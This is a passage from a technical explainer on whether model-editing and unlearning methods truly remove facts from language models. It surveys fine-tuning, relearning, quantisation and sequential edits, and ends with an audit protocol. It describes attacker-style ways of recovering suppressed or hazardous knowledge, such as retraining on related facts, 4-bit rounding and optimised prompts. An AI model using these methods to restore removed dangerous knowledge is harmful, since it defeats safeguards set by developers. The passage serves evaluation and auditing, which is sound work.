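Masks and spectral methods undo an edit deliberately, but later changes to the model can also weaken it by accident. After editing a model, developers often train it for new tasks, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or edit other facts. If one of these changes brings back "Seattle" without supplying it, the edited weights must still have held the fact.

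### Fine-tuning after an edit

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper alternative that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with

$$W + BA$$

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND and then fine-tuned them, in 254 configurations. They did not test ROME. For the fine-tuning, they used full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The main models have 1.5 to 8 billion weights.

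The table shows how often the new answer was the model's first choice on zsRE after 10,000 edits. The fine-tuning data were commonsense questions unrelated to the edits.

| Editor and model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
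| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 62.3% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning weakened most edits, but whether full fine-tuning or low-rank training did more damage depended on the model. Averaged over the three models and all batch sizes, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 38% of its original value, and the two low-rank methods lowered it by 29% to 30%. Llama 2 accounts for much of the full fine-tuning average, with a drop of 74% compared with less than 5% for GPT-J. Smaller batches of edits often lasted better. With 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA lowered the success rate only from 99.1% to 88.8%.

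The LoRA results show that an edit can stop working while its weight changes remain in the model. LoRA never changes the frozen matrix, so deleting $BA$ would restore the edited model exactly. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers that AlphaEdit had not changed. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 on CounterFact, edit success still fell from 100% to 60%. An edit depends on earlier layers to produce the right key and on later layers to pass on the value, and training can disturb either.

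AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit writes into directions that existing facts hardly use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without raising its loss. This explanation seems incomplete, because a plain gradient step on a matrix changes its output only for keys that overlap with those in the training texts. Fine-tuning should therefore not change a direction that no training text uses. It might instead weaken the edit by shifting the edited subject's key.

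The sizes of these effects are uncertain because some of the paper's figures conflict. Its abstract gives 25% as the largest share of successful edits that later failed, for AlphaEdit in GPT-J, but a fall from 89.8% to 50.0% means that at least 44% failed. The paper's conclusion that training all layers removes fewer edits than training only some is based on a score of 91% for AlphaEdit in Llama 2, but its main results give 49% to 57% for what appears to be the same setting.

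### Does the old answer come back?

The zsRE results can't show whether removal lasts, because the models mostly couldn't answer the questions correctly before the edits. CounterFact is more useful, because an edit there counts as faded once the original answer is again at least as probable as its replacement.

After AlphaEdit and full fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL preferred the new, false answer in only 19% to 22% of cases, about as often as the unedited model did in Meng and colleagues' tests (22.2%). The commonsense questions used for fine-tuning are unlikely to state people's mother tongues or the locations of company headquarters, so this is fairly good evidence that the original answers had survived the edit.

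The result for Llama 2 is harder to interpret. After the same fine-tuning, it preferred the new answer in 48% to 49% of cases, whether it had received 100 edits or 10,000. The unedited model did so in 20 of 100 sampled cases. A model that no longer distinguishes the two answers would score near 50%, so the fine-tuning may have damaged the old fact along with the edit. Giving an unedited copy the same fine-tuning and testing it on the same facts would test this explanation.

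Even when the old answer regains its lead over the new one, a third may outrank both. Cheng and colleagues give three examples of faded edits:

- The model had placed the origin of the television series *Savdhaan India* in Poland, and returned to India.
- An edit had moved Laurent Cars's employment from Paris to Philadelphia. The model then answered London.
- Asked which family Ramalinaceae belongs to, the model answered "Ramalinaceae".

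They observe that a model often falls back on a more common word of the same kind, but they don't count how often. An answer of "London" doesn't show whether the fact survived, since "Paris" could be a close second. Checking the ranks of all three answers would be more informative than checking only the first choice.

A few edits failed at first and began to work after fine-tuning. One was meant to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, but the edited model's output was "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" only afterward. Cheng and colleagues suspect that other edits in the batch had suppressed the English answer and that fine-tuning removed those edits.

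Fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, weakened edits more than fine-tuning on the commonsense questions did. For 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, success was 75.6% instead of 89.9%. But HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia and may restate some of the original facts, so this result is weaker evidence about what the weights still hold.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

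Ordinary fine-tuning may fail to bring back a fact only because nothing in the training texts reactivates it. In their relearning test, Deeb and Roger deliberately try to recover the facts by retraining the model on some of the unlearned ones, $T$, and testing it on others, $V$, that $T$ doesn't help to guess. Training the model to reveal $T$ may reveal $V$ too if unlearning merely hid all the facts in a similar way, but $V$ should stay unknown if unlearning removed them.

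One of their datasets has questions about the years of major twentieth-century events, and others cover school and professional subjects and hazardous knowledge. Each dataset has five groups of 157 questions, and the researchers retrain on four and test on the fifth. They unlearn the facts as plain sentences but retrain and test with multiple-choice questions, so that success doesn't depend on one format.

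Training on multiple-choice questions could also make a model better at answering them in general. To allow for this, they retrain the original model in the same way and compare:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

A 2024 study tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference was the baseline in Li and colleagues' experiments. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's internal states on unwanted text and preserves them elsewhere. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For facts the models learned in their main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, at settings that reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

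The ratio slightly exaggerates the recovery because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose the original model gets 60% of four-option questions right. A model with no knowledge would get 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. At a rate of 88%, the unlearned model would score 53% and would have regained about four-fifths of what the original knew beyond guessing. This is still strong evidence that most of the information had stayed in the weights.

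Deeb and Roger also taught a model randomly generated birthdays in a late round of training, then used unlearning to remove them. Their results suggest that unlearning can look more robust on facts learned this late than it is on facts from the main training. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, where the model also learns about invented authors in a late round of training.

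They didn't test ROME or MEMIT. Training on wrong answers has the aim most similar to a replacement edit, but it can spread the change over the whole model. The shared-mask experiment is closer to a relearning test of ROME and MEMIT, because the mask is also learned from one set of edits and tested on another. However, the mask only deletes weights from one matrix, whereas retraining can adjust all the model's weights.

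Relearning can also move a concept to different neurons. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the neurons for a concept from language models. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the models quickly learned to represent the concept again using neurons with similar meanings. Deleting the neurons that represent "Seattle" therefore doesn't prevent other neurons from representing it later. The quick relearning doesn't show that the pruned models retained knowledge of the concept, because a model with similar concepts might also learn a new one quickly.

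### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a model before releasing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. NF4, a common 4-bit format, gives each weight one of 16 levels, which are rescaled for different parts of the model. Suppose two neighbouring levels are 0.010 and 0.011, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.0102 to 0.0103. Both values round to 0.010. If this happens to nearly every weight, the compressed model nearly matches a compressed copy of the original, and the supposedly forgotten material returns.

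Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measured how small the changes are. In Llama 3.1 8B the narrowest gap between levels is about 0.00084, and the changes made by existing unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller. The researchers explain this with a bound on how far each weight can move. If an unlearning method changes $n$ weights and may raise the loss on retained text by at most $\epsilon$, the typical change is at most

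$$|\Delta\theta_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{n\bar F}}$$

where $\bar F$ measures how sensitive the retained text is to those weights. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\bar F$ around 1 and all 8 billion weights in play, the limit is about 0.0000022. It reaches the gap between levels only if the method changes fewer than about 57,000 weights.

Rounding doesn't cancel every small change, though, because a weight close to a rounding boundary can still cross it. A change one-hundredth the size of the gap between levels would move roughly one weight in a hundred by a whole level, so part of the unlearning may survive.

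The measured effects of compression vary widely. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), which first documented the problem, reported recovery of up to 83%, according to Sadhu and colleagues. In their own multiple-choice tests on hazardous biology, models treated with gradient-based methods regained far less, at most 5 to 7 percentage points of accuracy. The methods that held up under compression mostly had little effect to begin with, lowering accuracy on the unwanted material by an average of 1.6 points across 94 experiments.

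Their remedy, MANSU, first identifies the ten MLP layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers. It then trains only the weights in those layers that matter little to retained text, and enlarges any change smaller than the narrowest gap to match that gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, compression lowered accuracy on the unwanted questions by a further 4 points instead of raising it.

Sadhu and colleagues say this step guarantees that the changes survive. But NF4's levels are unevenly spaced, so a weight between two widely separated levels could still round back to its old level. Even if every changed weight ends up at a new level and the update persists, the fact may not be gone.

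Sadhu and colleagues cite ROME and MEMIT for their findings about where facts are stored, but test neither. ROME's edits may survive compression better than those of methods that spread small changes over the whole model. In GPT-J, ROME changes one matrix of 67 million weights, about 1% of the total. For the edited key, those changes all push the output towards "Paris", whereas rounding errors push it in many directions and partly cancel, so the model might still answer "Paris" after compression. Testing this would take little compute, and the test should record the probability of "Seattle" as well as whether the model still answers "Paris".

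### One edit after another

A developer who receives deletion requests over several months may have to edit the same model many times. ROME's formula shows how a later edit disturbs an earlier one. Suppose that the first edit made the matrix $W'$ return $v_1$ for key $k_1$. After a second edit, which assigns $v_2$ to $k_2$, the output for the first key becomes

$$W''k_1 = v_1 + (v_2 - W'k_2)\,\frac{k_2^T C^{-1}k_1}{k_2^T C^{-1}k_2}$$

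The second term is zero only if $k_1$ has no component along the second edit's input direction.

In the two-by-two example with uncorrelated entries, the first edit made the Space Needle's key $(1, 0)$ return $(0, 3)$, a score of 0 for Seattle and 3 for Paris. Suppose another Seattle landmark has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first edit changed its output from $(3.4, 0)$ to $(1.6, 1.8)$, which wrongly puts Paris ahead. If a second edit restores this landmark's original output, the Space Needle's output becomes $(1.08, 1.92)$. "Paris" still leads, but "Seattle" has regained about a third of its original score.

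The repair produced that score by changing the matrix to return Seattle for a similar key. So if later edits concern the same city and an old answer reappears, that isn't evidence that the answer remained in the weights after the first edit.

Small disturbances like these add up. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly to the same model. At first the model gradually lost earlier edits and became worse at other tasks. Then its performance collapsed abruptly. The formula accounts for the gradual phase. Some of the sudden collapses may be due to the mixture of keys in ROME's released code, which can make a single update very large.

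Correcting that code removes one cause, and AlphaEdit's projection reduces interference with existing facts. But Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit also deteriorates after several thousand successive edits. Its edits were also generally the more fragile under fine-tuning.

A collapsed model no longer gives the Space Needle's city, but it no longer produces useful text either, so collapse is a poor way to delete a fact. Losing an earlier edit also doesn't necessarily mean that the model recovers the old fact.

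### Do edits to whole concepts last longer?

ROME and MEMIT change a model's answer about one fact at a time, so related facts survive and might help rebuild the deleted one. Removing a whole concept should leave less to rebuild from. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested this idea on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

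They combine two edits. The first, which they call SNMF after the factorisation it uses, folds a form of directional ablation into the MLP weights. The researchers run the model on 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and factorise the MLP activations into features that each involve a small group of neurons. Another language model selects the features that match the concept. For each one they compute a direction $\hat f$ that its neurons read from the residual stream, and another that they write to it. They then change each neuron's input or output weights $w$ to

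$$w' = w - \delta\,(w\cdot\hat f)\,\hat f$$

With $\delta = 1$, this removes the component along $\hat f$. In Llama, the edit affects fewer than 5% of the MLP neurons. The other neurons and the attention layers can still write along the same direction, so the edit isn't equivalent to a hook that clears the direction everywhere.

The second edit, EMBER (embedding erasure), changes the vectors that represent individual tokens before the first layer. A token such as "Hogwarts" already carries information about Harry Potter there, and editing the MLPs leaves it intact. EMBER approximates each embedding $e_t$ as a sum of shared features $z_i$ with strengths $Y_{i,t}$, and subtracts those in the set $F$ that belong to the concept:

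$$e_t' = e_t - \delta \sum_{i\in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any concept.

To test durability, Suslik and colleagues trained the altered models for two passes over paragraphs that discuss the concept without directly answering the test questions. They also tested RMU and CRISP, which trains a model to suppress a concept's sparse-autoencoder features. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions about the concept, where guessing scores 25%.

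| Method | Llama, after erasure | Llama, after relearning | Gemma, after erasure | Gemma, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% | 43% | 56% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% | 33% | 55% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% | 29% | 42% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% | 38% | about 44% |

Before erasure, Llama scored 84% and Gemma 73%. Testing immediately after erasure can mislead. After RMU, Llama scored slightly below chance, which looked like complete removal, but it then recovered most of the lost accuracy.

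SNMF with EMBER regained only 6 points in each model, and the gain seems to have been small mostly because of SNMF. In a repeat with five concepts on Llama, SNMF alone rose from 45% to 54% and the combination from 32% to 41%, so EMBER lowered the starting point but not the 9-point gain. With RMU, however, EMBER cut the gain from 45 points to 22. Projecting directions out of the weights therefore held up better under this training than fine-tuning the model to forget, although SNMF alone also left more of the concept accessible at the start.

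These relearning results are better than those of earlier methods, but there are three reasons not to treat them as removal. The first is that there is no comparison with a model that never learned the concept. Such a model might also reach 35% after reading paragraphs about Harry Potter, which would make the result look very good, or it might stay at 25%, which would suggest that some of the knowledge survived the removal.

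The edits also often don't set the unwanted component to zero. Suslik and colleagues chose EMBER's strength $\delta$ from values between 0.5 and 200, and found that erasure improved rapidly up to about 50. At $\delta = 50$, the edit multiplies the concept's component of the embedding by −49, so the information is still there. Later layers can't use it in that form, which is closer to blocking access than to deletion.

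Finally, a distorted embedding may prevent the model from producing the right keys even though the MLPs still store the values. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in models such as Gemma, which use the same matrix for embeddings and output scores. EMBER edits only the embedding copy, so someone could restore the original embeddings from the output copy. They also note that editing English tokens wouldn't suppress the concept in other languages.

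The edits also damage related knowledge. In Llama, accuracy on similar topics fell from 92% to 76% with SNMF and EMBER. After the same edits targeted Valentine's Day, a request for a romantic film produced a loop of repeated text.

The comparison didn't include ROME or MEMIT, so the results don't show that concept edits outlast theirs. But neither editor changes the embeddings, so both leave in place any information the embeddings hold about a subject. That leftover information probably matters less for the Space Needle than for Hogwarts, because "Space" and "Needle" are ordinary words. Suslik and colleagues expect that embeddings may be a poor target for narrow or rare concepts.

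Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, stay closer to ROME and combine its chosen key with an ablated output direction. They map the keys of the unwanted facts to a neutral target, such as the signal that ends a text. At the same time they multiply the edited matrix by a projection that prevents it from writing along the old values $M_f$:

$$\tilde W = P\tilde D W, \qquad M_f^T P = 0$$

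The matrix $\tilde D$ is fitted to the new target and to 100,000 other associations that should stay the same. Because $P$ acts on every output, the matrix can't return the old value vector, even for a key the editor never considered. In the two-by-two example, the old value is $(3, 0)$, so $P$ also removes Seattle for the separate route $(0, 1)$.

A real value vector mixes the city with everything else the layer retrieves. Suppose the old value was $(3, 4)$, with the second number now standing for "tower". Projecting out that mixture would change another key's value from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.28, -0.96)$, which still favours Seattle. Other layers can also supply the city. Lin and colleagues report better unlearning than existing editing baselines, but the construction does not prevent later training from writing along the old direction again.

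MUDMAN, the method of Sondej and colleagues, makes resistance to retraining part of the objective. It periodically copies the model, trains the copy on the unwanted material, and uses the copy to calculate which changes would cause forgetting. It then applies those changes to the main model. Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant circuits dormant. Dormant circuits don't affect the output, so gradient descent can't find and remove them. Training the copy is meant to reactivate these circuits so that they can be removed.

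The method applies a change to a weight only if it wouldn't harm retained text:

$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } \text{sign}(g_u) = \text{sign}(g_r) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g_u$ is the gradient for forgetting and $g_r$ the gradient for retaining. Sondej and colleagues report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method designed to resist retraining. Their models are small, with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion weights, and they didn't test ROME or MEMIT. In their test the attacker retrains on the unwanted material itself, so it measures how hard the material is to relearn, not how much the weights still hold. They recommend the test by Deeb and Roger to settle that question.

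Sondej and colleagues found that changing the second matrix of an MLP, the one ROME and MEMIT edit, tended to harm general performance without contributing much to durable unlearning. Changing the first matrix worked best. They think this is because the first matrix can switch a neuron off, and gradient descent can't update the weights of a neuron that never fires. But the neuron's output weights stay in the file. If they hold "Seattle", retraining may fail to recover it even though anyone who reactivates the neuron could.

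## How should a claim of permanent removal be tested?

An auditor testing a claim of removal needs the altered model, the developer's list of deleted facts and, ideally, the original model. The same test works for weight edits and ablations because it measures what someone can still get out of the model, regardless of how the method is supposed to work.

### Writing the claim down

The claim "We have permanently removed the Space Needle's location" is too vague to test, so the auditor first agrees on a precise version with the developer. They should specify whether the claim covers only the triple (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) or also the reversed statement, the same fact in other languages, and facts that imply the city. They should also specify which sense of "permanent" the developer means (persistence, completeness or durability), who might try to recover the fact, and what access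 that person has.

One testable version of the claim would be that someone with the weights and 20 guesses will find the city of a deleted landmark no more often than the city of a landmark the model never learned about, even after 500 steps of training on text that mentions neither.

Shankar and colleagues sort attackers by access. Black-box attackers can only send prompts, gray-box attackers also know something about the model, such as its architecture or that someone applied an unlearning method, and white-box attackers have the weights. The survey also matches the depth of removal to the kind of material: suppressing outputs is enough for copyrighted text, personal data requires weakening its internal trace, and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. It seems safer to set the standard by access, because once the weights are public, a home address needs to be removed as thoroughly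 as a weapon recipe.

Persistence is the easiest property to check. The auditor loads the saved file on a clean machine, without the developer's code, and repeats the usual prompt. A hooked ablation fails this test, while a folded ablation or a ROME edit should pass.

The auditor should choose the tests, the number of guesses and the acceptable margin before seeing any results, and should tune prompts and layers on a separate set of facts. In Patil and colleagues' experiments, the attacks gained little from more than 20 guesses, so 20 is a reasonable starting point.

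### Seven tests

The last column lists explanations that predict the same result.

| Test | Removal | Suppression | Relocated access | Cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Seattle" appears no more often than a guess would | It returns on wordings that miss the override | It returns on wordings that use another route | Suppression and relocated access |
| Connected facts | The model gives only what other facts imply | It may also give answers that depend on "Seattle" | It may also give answers that depend on "Seattle" | All three, unless the answer must pass through the deleted fact |
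| Logit lens on the usual prompt | Nothing beyond a guess | "Seattle" rises, then fades | Nothing beyond a guess | Removal and relocated access |
| New probe on the usual prompt | No better than on a control | Better than on a control | No better than on a control | Removal and relocated access |
| Ablating the edited layer, usual prompt | "Seattle" stays away | It returns if that layer held the override | It usually stays away | Removal and relocated access |
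| Relearning | The fact returns at the pace of a new one | It returns faster | It returns faster | Suppression and relocated access |
| Quantisation | "Seattle" stays away | It may return | It may return | Suppression and relocated access; all three if nothing returns |

Combining the logit lens with rephrased questions can distinguish explanations that one test alone can't. If the logit lens shows "Seattle" rising and then fading across the layers on the usual prompt, the edit has suppressed it. If "Seattle" doesn't appear in the lens on that prompt but the model gives it in answer to a rephrased question, the edit has probably changed how the model accesses the fact, although an override in the first few layers would produce the same pattern.

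*Rephrasing* should vary the format as well as the wording. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) evaluates the same unlearned Llama 3.2 models on two sets of questions. The models seemed to have forgotten the topic and kept everything else when tested on the narrower set, but some hadn't forgotten the topic at all when tested on the broader one. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a similar gap between formats. With an optimised prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on questions about hazardous biology when it only had to pick a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. They recommend reporting the results for each format.

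*Connected facts* may allow someone to rebuild a removed fact. A model that no longer states the Space Needle's location may still know that it opened for the 1962 world's fair and that Seattle hosted that fair. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) scores such a path by the fact the model is least confident of, so a path with one fact at 90% and another at 60% scores 60%. The path counts as cut once the model has no confidence in one of its facts or gets it wrong. An intact path matters if the claim of removal covers inference, but a model that had never read the location could follow it too.

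Probes need retraining after an ablation, because an old probe will fail if the ablation deleted the direction it read, whatever else remains. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a state stores one value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the first number leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from that perfectly. Jiang found the same thing in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang ablated the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

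*Ablating the edited layer* means replacing its output with the output it gives for an unfamiliar landmark. If the model then answers "Seattle" more often than it would by guessing, other parts of the model can supply the answer. This test works well for ROME, which edits one layer. For a hooked ablation, the equivalent test is deleting the hook. A folded ablation has no separate signal to switch off, so the auditor must rely more on new probes and relearning.

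*Quantisation* takes little compute to test, but passing is weak evidence of removal. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), models treated with methods meant to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. The effect depends on the method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) uses four measures of how much a model still remembers. Rounding raised all four for a method called SimNPO, one of them from 0 to 71, and lowered all four for RMU. Relearning recovered most of what RMU had hidden, so a method can pass this test without removing much.

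### Facts planted in one copy of a model

Auditors rarely have a copy of the model that never saw the fact, so researchers train smaller models and plant invented facts in one copy but not in another.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion weights. They trained both models in a pair on nearly the same web text, but inserted extra passages into the text for one of them. These included biographies of invented people, with nine attributes such as a nationality, a birthday and a random identifier. The researchers randomly chose how many times each passage would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), and removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the passages. This provides two controls: the model trained without the inserted passages, and the passages that appeared zero times in the other model's training text.

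They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on one of a pair of 8-billion-weight models. That model had read a set of biographies 256 times, while the other, the control, had never read them. They tried to make the first model forget half of the biographies, so that it did no better on them than the control, while retaining the other half. All three methods moved the model towards the control on the biographies to be forgotten, but none fully succeeded, and all of them also damaged its knowledge of the biographies it should have kept. The control is needed to show how far accuracy should fall, because testing the altered model alone can't establish this.

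These controls work well only for facts the model has read often. Wei and colleagues tested several methods of detecting whether a model had read a biography. The simplest method perfectly separated biographies that appeared 256 times in the training data from those that never appeared. For biographies that appeared once, the best score was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor therefore has to plant a fact many times, because otherwise the model may not learn it and there would be nothing to delete.

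The separate model is also a cleaner control than the passages with zero copies. On some benchmark questions with zero copies, accuracy differed slightly from the separate model's, probably because the other model had been trained on similar questions.

The planted answers must also be hard to guess from one another. Feng and colleagues tested this with TOFU's invented authors and Phi-1.5, a model that predates them. Training the model on questions about some of these authors made it significantly better at answering questions about others who were absent from its training data. The invented authors presumably share patterns that a model can learn. An auditor who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that old knowledge had returned.

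Random birthdays leak much less. When Deeb and Roger ran their relearning test on a model that had never learned the birthdays, its accuracy on the held-out ones reached at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. With 157 questions in each of two runs, the margin of error is up to 5.5 points. They also reported the best result across several learning rates and training lengths, which would raise the figure even if nothing had leaked.

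Other designs need fewer resources. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trains GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million weights from scratch on synthetic biographies, and varies the sentence templates during testing so that a model can't succeed by repeating a memorised string. *RESTOR* (2024) corrupts a model's knowledge with planted documents, applies unlearning and compares the result with an ideal model. That comparison suits claims about removing a false fact, where the model should return to what it knew before.

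Success at removing planted facts is evidence that an editing method works, but it is weaker evidence that the method can remove facts about the Space Needle, which a real model has encountered in many different wordings throughout its training.

### Facts the model never knew

An auditor who can't train a second model can compare the deleted facts with facts of the same type that the model never knew, such as the locations of other landmarks. The rate at which the tests "recover" the facts the model never knew estimates how often guessing succeeds.

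Patil and colleagues counted a fact as known if GPT-J's continuation of the prompt contained the answer, and only 34% of the CounterFact facts with one-token answers qualified. Treating the other 66% as unknown and using them as controls would bias the comparison. The model may know some of them and have failed only on that prompt, which would make the guessing rate look too high. The selection also excludes every fact that the model happened to guess correctly, which would make the rate look too low.

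It is better to choose the controls without testing the model on them. Landmarks that opened after the model's training cutoff are good controls because their names contain the same kinds of hints as other landmarks' names. The auditor should match them to the deleted facts by country and by how common the answer is. Otherwise, a list of 20 large American cities could include the answers for most of one group and very few of the other.

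### Checking the probe

A probe can score well by memorising its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags, which it could learn only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

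| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The control revealed a large difference between probes that scored equally well on the real task. It also showed that the larger probe could be improved by cutting its hidden layer to 10 units, which barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, didn't reliably help.

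Later papers found weaknesses in this control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the probed model had random weights. The score therefore depends on the model's states as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

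The random labels should therefore preserve any shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict, from a model's state at some position in the text, whether its answer will succeed. A probe could do well by learning which positions usually lead to success, so the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

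For deleted facts, the auditor can train the probe on some landmarks and test it on others, so that memorising the first group doesn't help. With this split, shuffled labels should give chance accuracy, and anything higher points to a mistake in the setup. But shuffling can't show whether the probe is guessing a city from the landmark's name. To check that, the auditor needs facts the model never knew or a model that never learned the deleted facts.

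*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) compares Llama 2 with a version trained to unlearn Harry Potter. On easy questions, trained probes were about equally accurate on both models, and more accurate than Llama 2's own answers. The unlearning evidently left intact most of what these probes could read. But without a comparison model that had not been trained on the books, it is hard to tell how much of that accuracy reflects knowledge of Harry Potter rather than guessing.

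### Tests that supply the answer

A relearning test can itself teach the model the fact, so the auditor should train the altered model on deleted facts and on facts it never knew, in the same format, and count the steps it needs to learn each group. If the deleted facts take 20 steps and the new ones 80, the model probably retained something that helped it relearn them. Deeb and Roger avoid supplying the tested answers by training the model on some deleted facts and testing it on others.

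Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. An auditor who uses a different format may therefore miss knowledge that a better-informed attacker could recover.

Even a prompt can contain answers if a computer has optimised it. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

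$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

while giving the right letter for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. In principle, the prompt could hold all those answers. But the researchers who had used such prompts optimised them on fewer than ten questions, and so few questions can't reveal the answers to the rest.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, and used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt for it. The same prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they interpret as evidence that the prompt supplied knowledge. But the prompt might instead have helped the original model use knowledge it already had, since nobody had removed any. Running the same experiment on a model that never learned the material would distinguish between these explanations.

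They recommend that evaluators limit how much information a test may supply and disclose that limit. In the Space Needle example, the auditor could also give each optimised prompt to a never-trained model and count only the difference between the two models' results.

### Edits that remove nothing

An auditor also has to know whether the tests would detect a fact that had survived. One way to find out is to run them on an edit of the same size that deletes nothing in particular. For ROME, the auditor can keep the edit's input direction $u$ but replace its correction with a random vector $r$ of the same length:

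$$W_{rand} = W + r\,u^T, \qquad \|r\| = \|v_* - Wk_*\|$$

With $u$ scaled so that $u^Tk_* = 1$, the matrix returns $Wk_* + r$ for the edited key, which is the old value plus noise. The model may well stop outputting "Seattle". If the random edit passes the tests as easily as the real one, those tests can't distinguish removal from noise.

For an ablation, the equivalent control is to delete the same number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did. Jiang ran this control after using INLP to delete every direction from which a linear probe could decode the target. Two models pretrained on ordinary text lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task after the targeted deletion, but under 3% after random deletions of the same size. The sizes have to match because, on the bracket task, random deletions also began to do harm beyond about 32 directions.

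Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew unlearning had hidden knowledge without removing it. They taught it random birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then applied unlearning with the first half frozen, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. Their relearning test therefore detects this kind of hiding. An auditor could run the other six tests on the same sort of model before trusting a negative result.

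### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented, although 38% is also the best-known recovery rate from Patil and colleagues' experiments.

A developer deletes 200 facts from a model. An auditor tries to recover each fact with rephrased prompts and 20 guesses, and does the same for 200 matched facts the model never learned.

| | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted facts | 76 of 200 | 38% |
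| Never-known facts | 30 of 200 | 15% |

The excess is 23 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{200} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.08$$

so the excess is probably between 15 and 31 points. Guessing doesn't explain the result, and the claim of removal fails.

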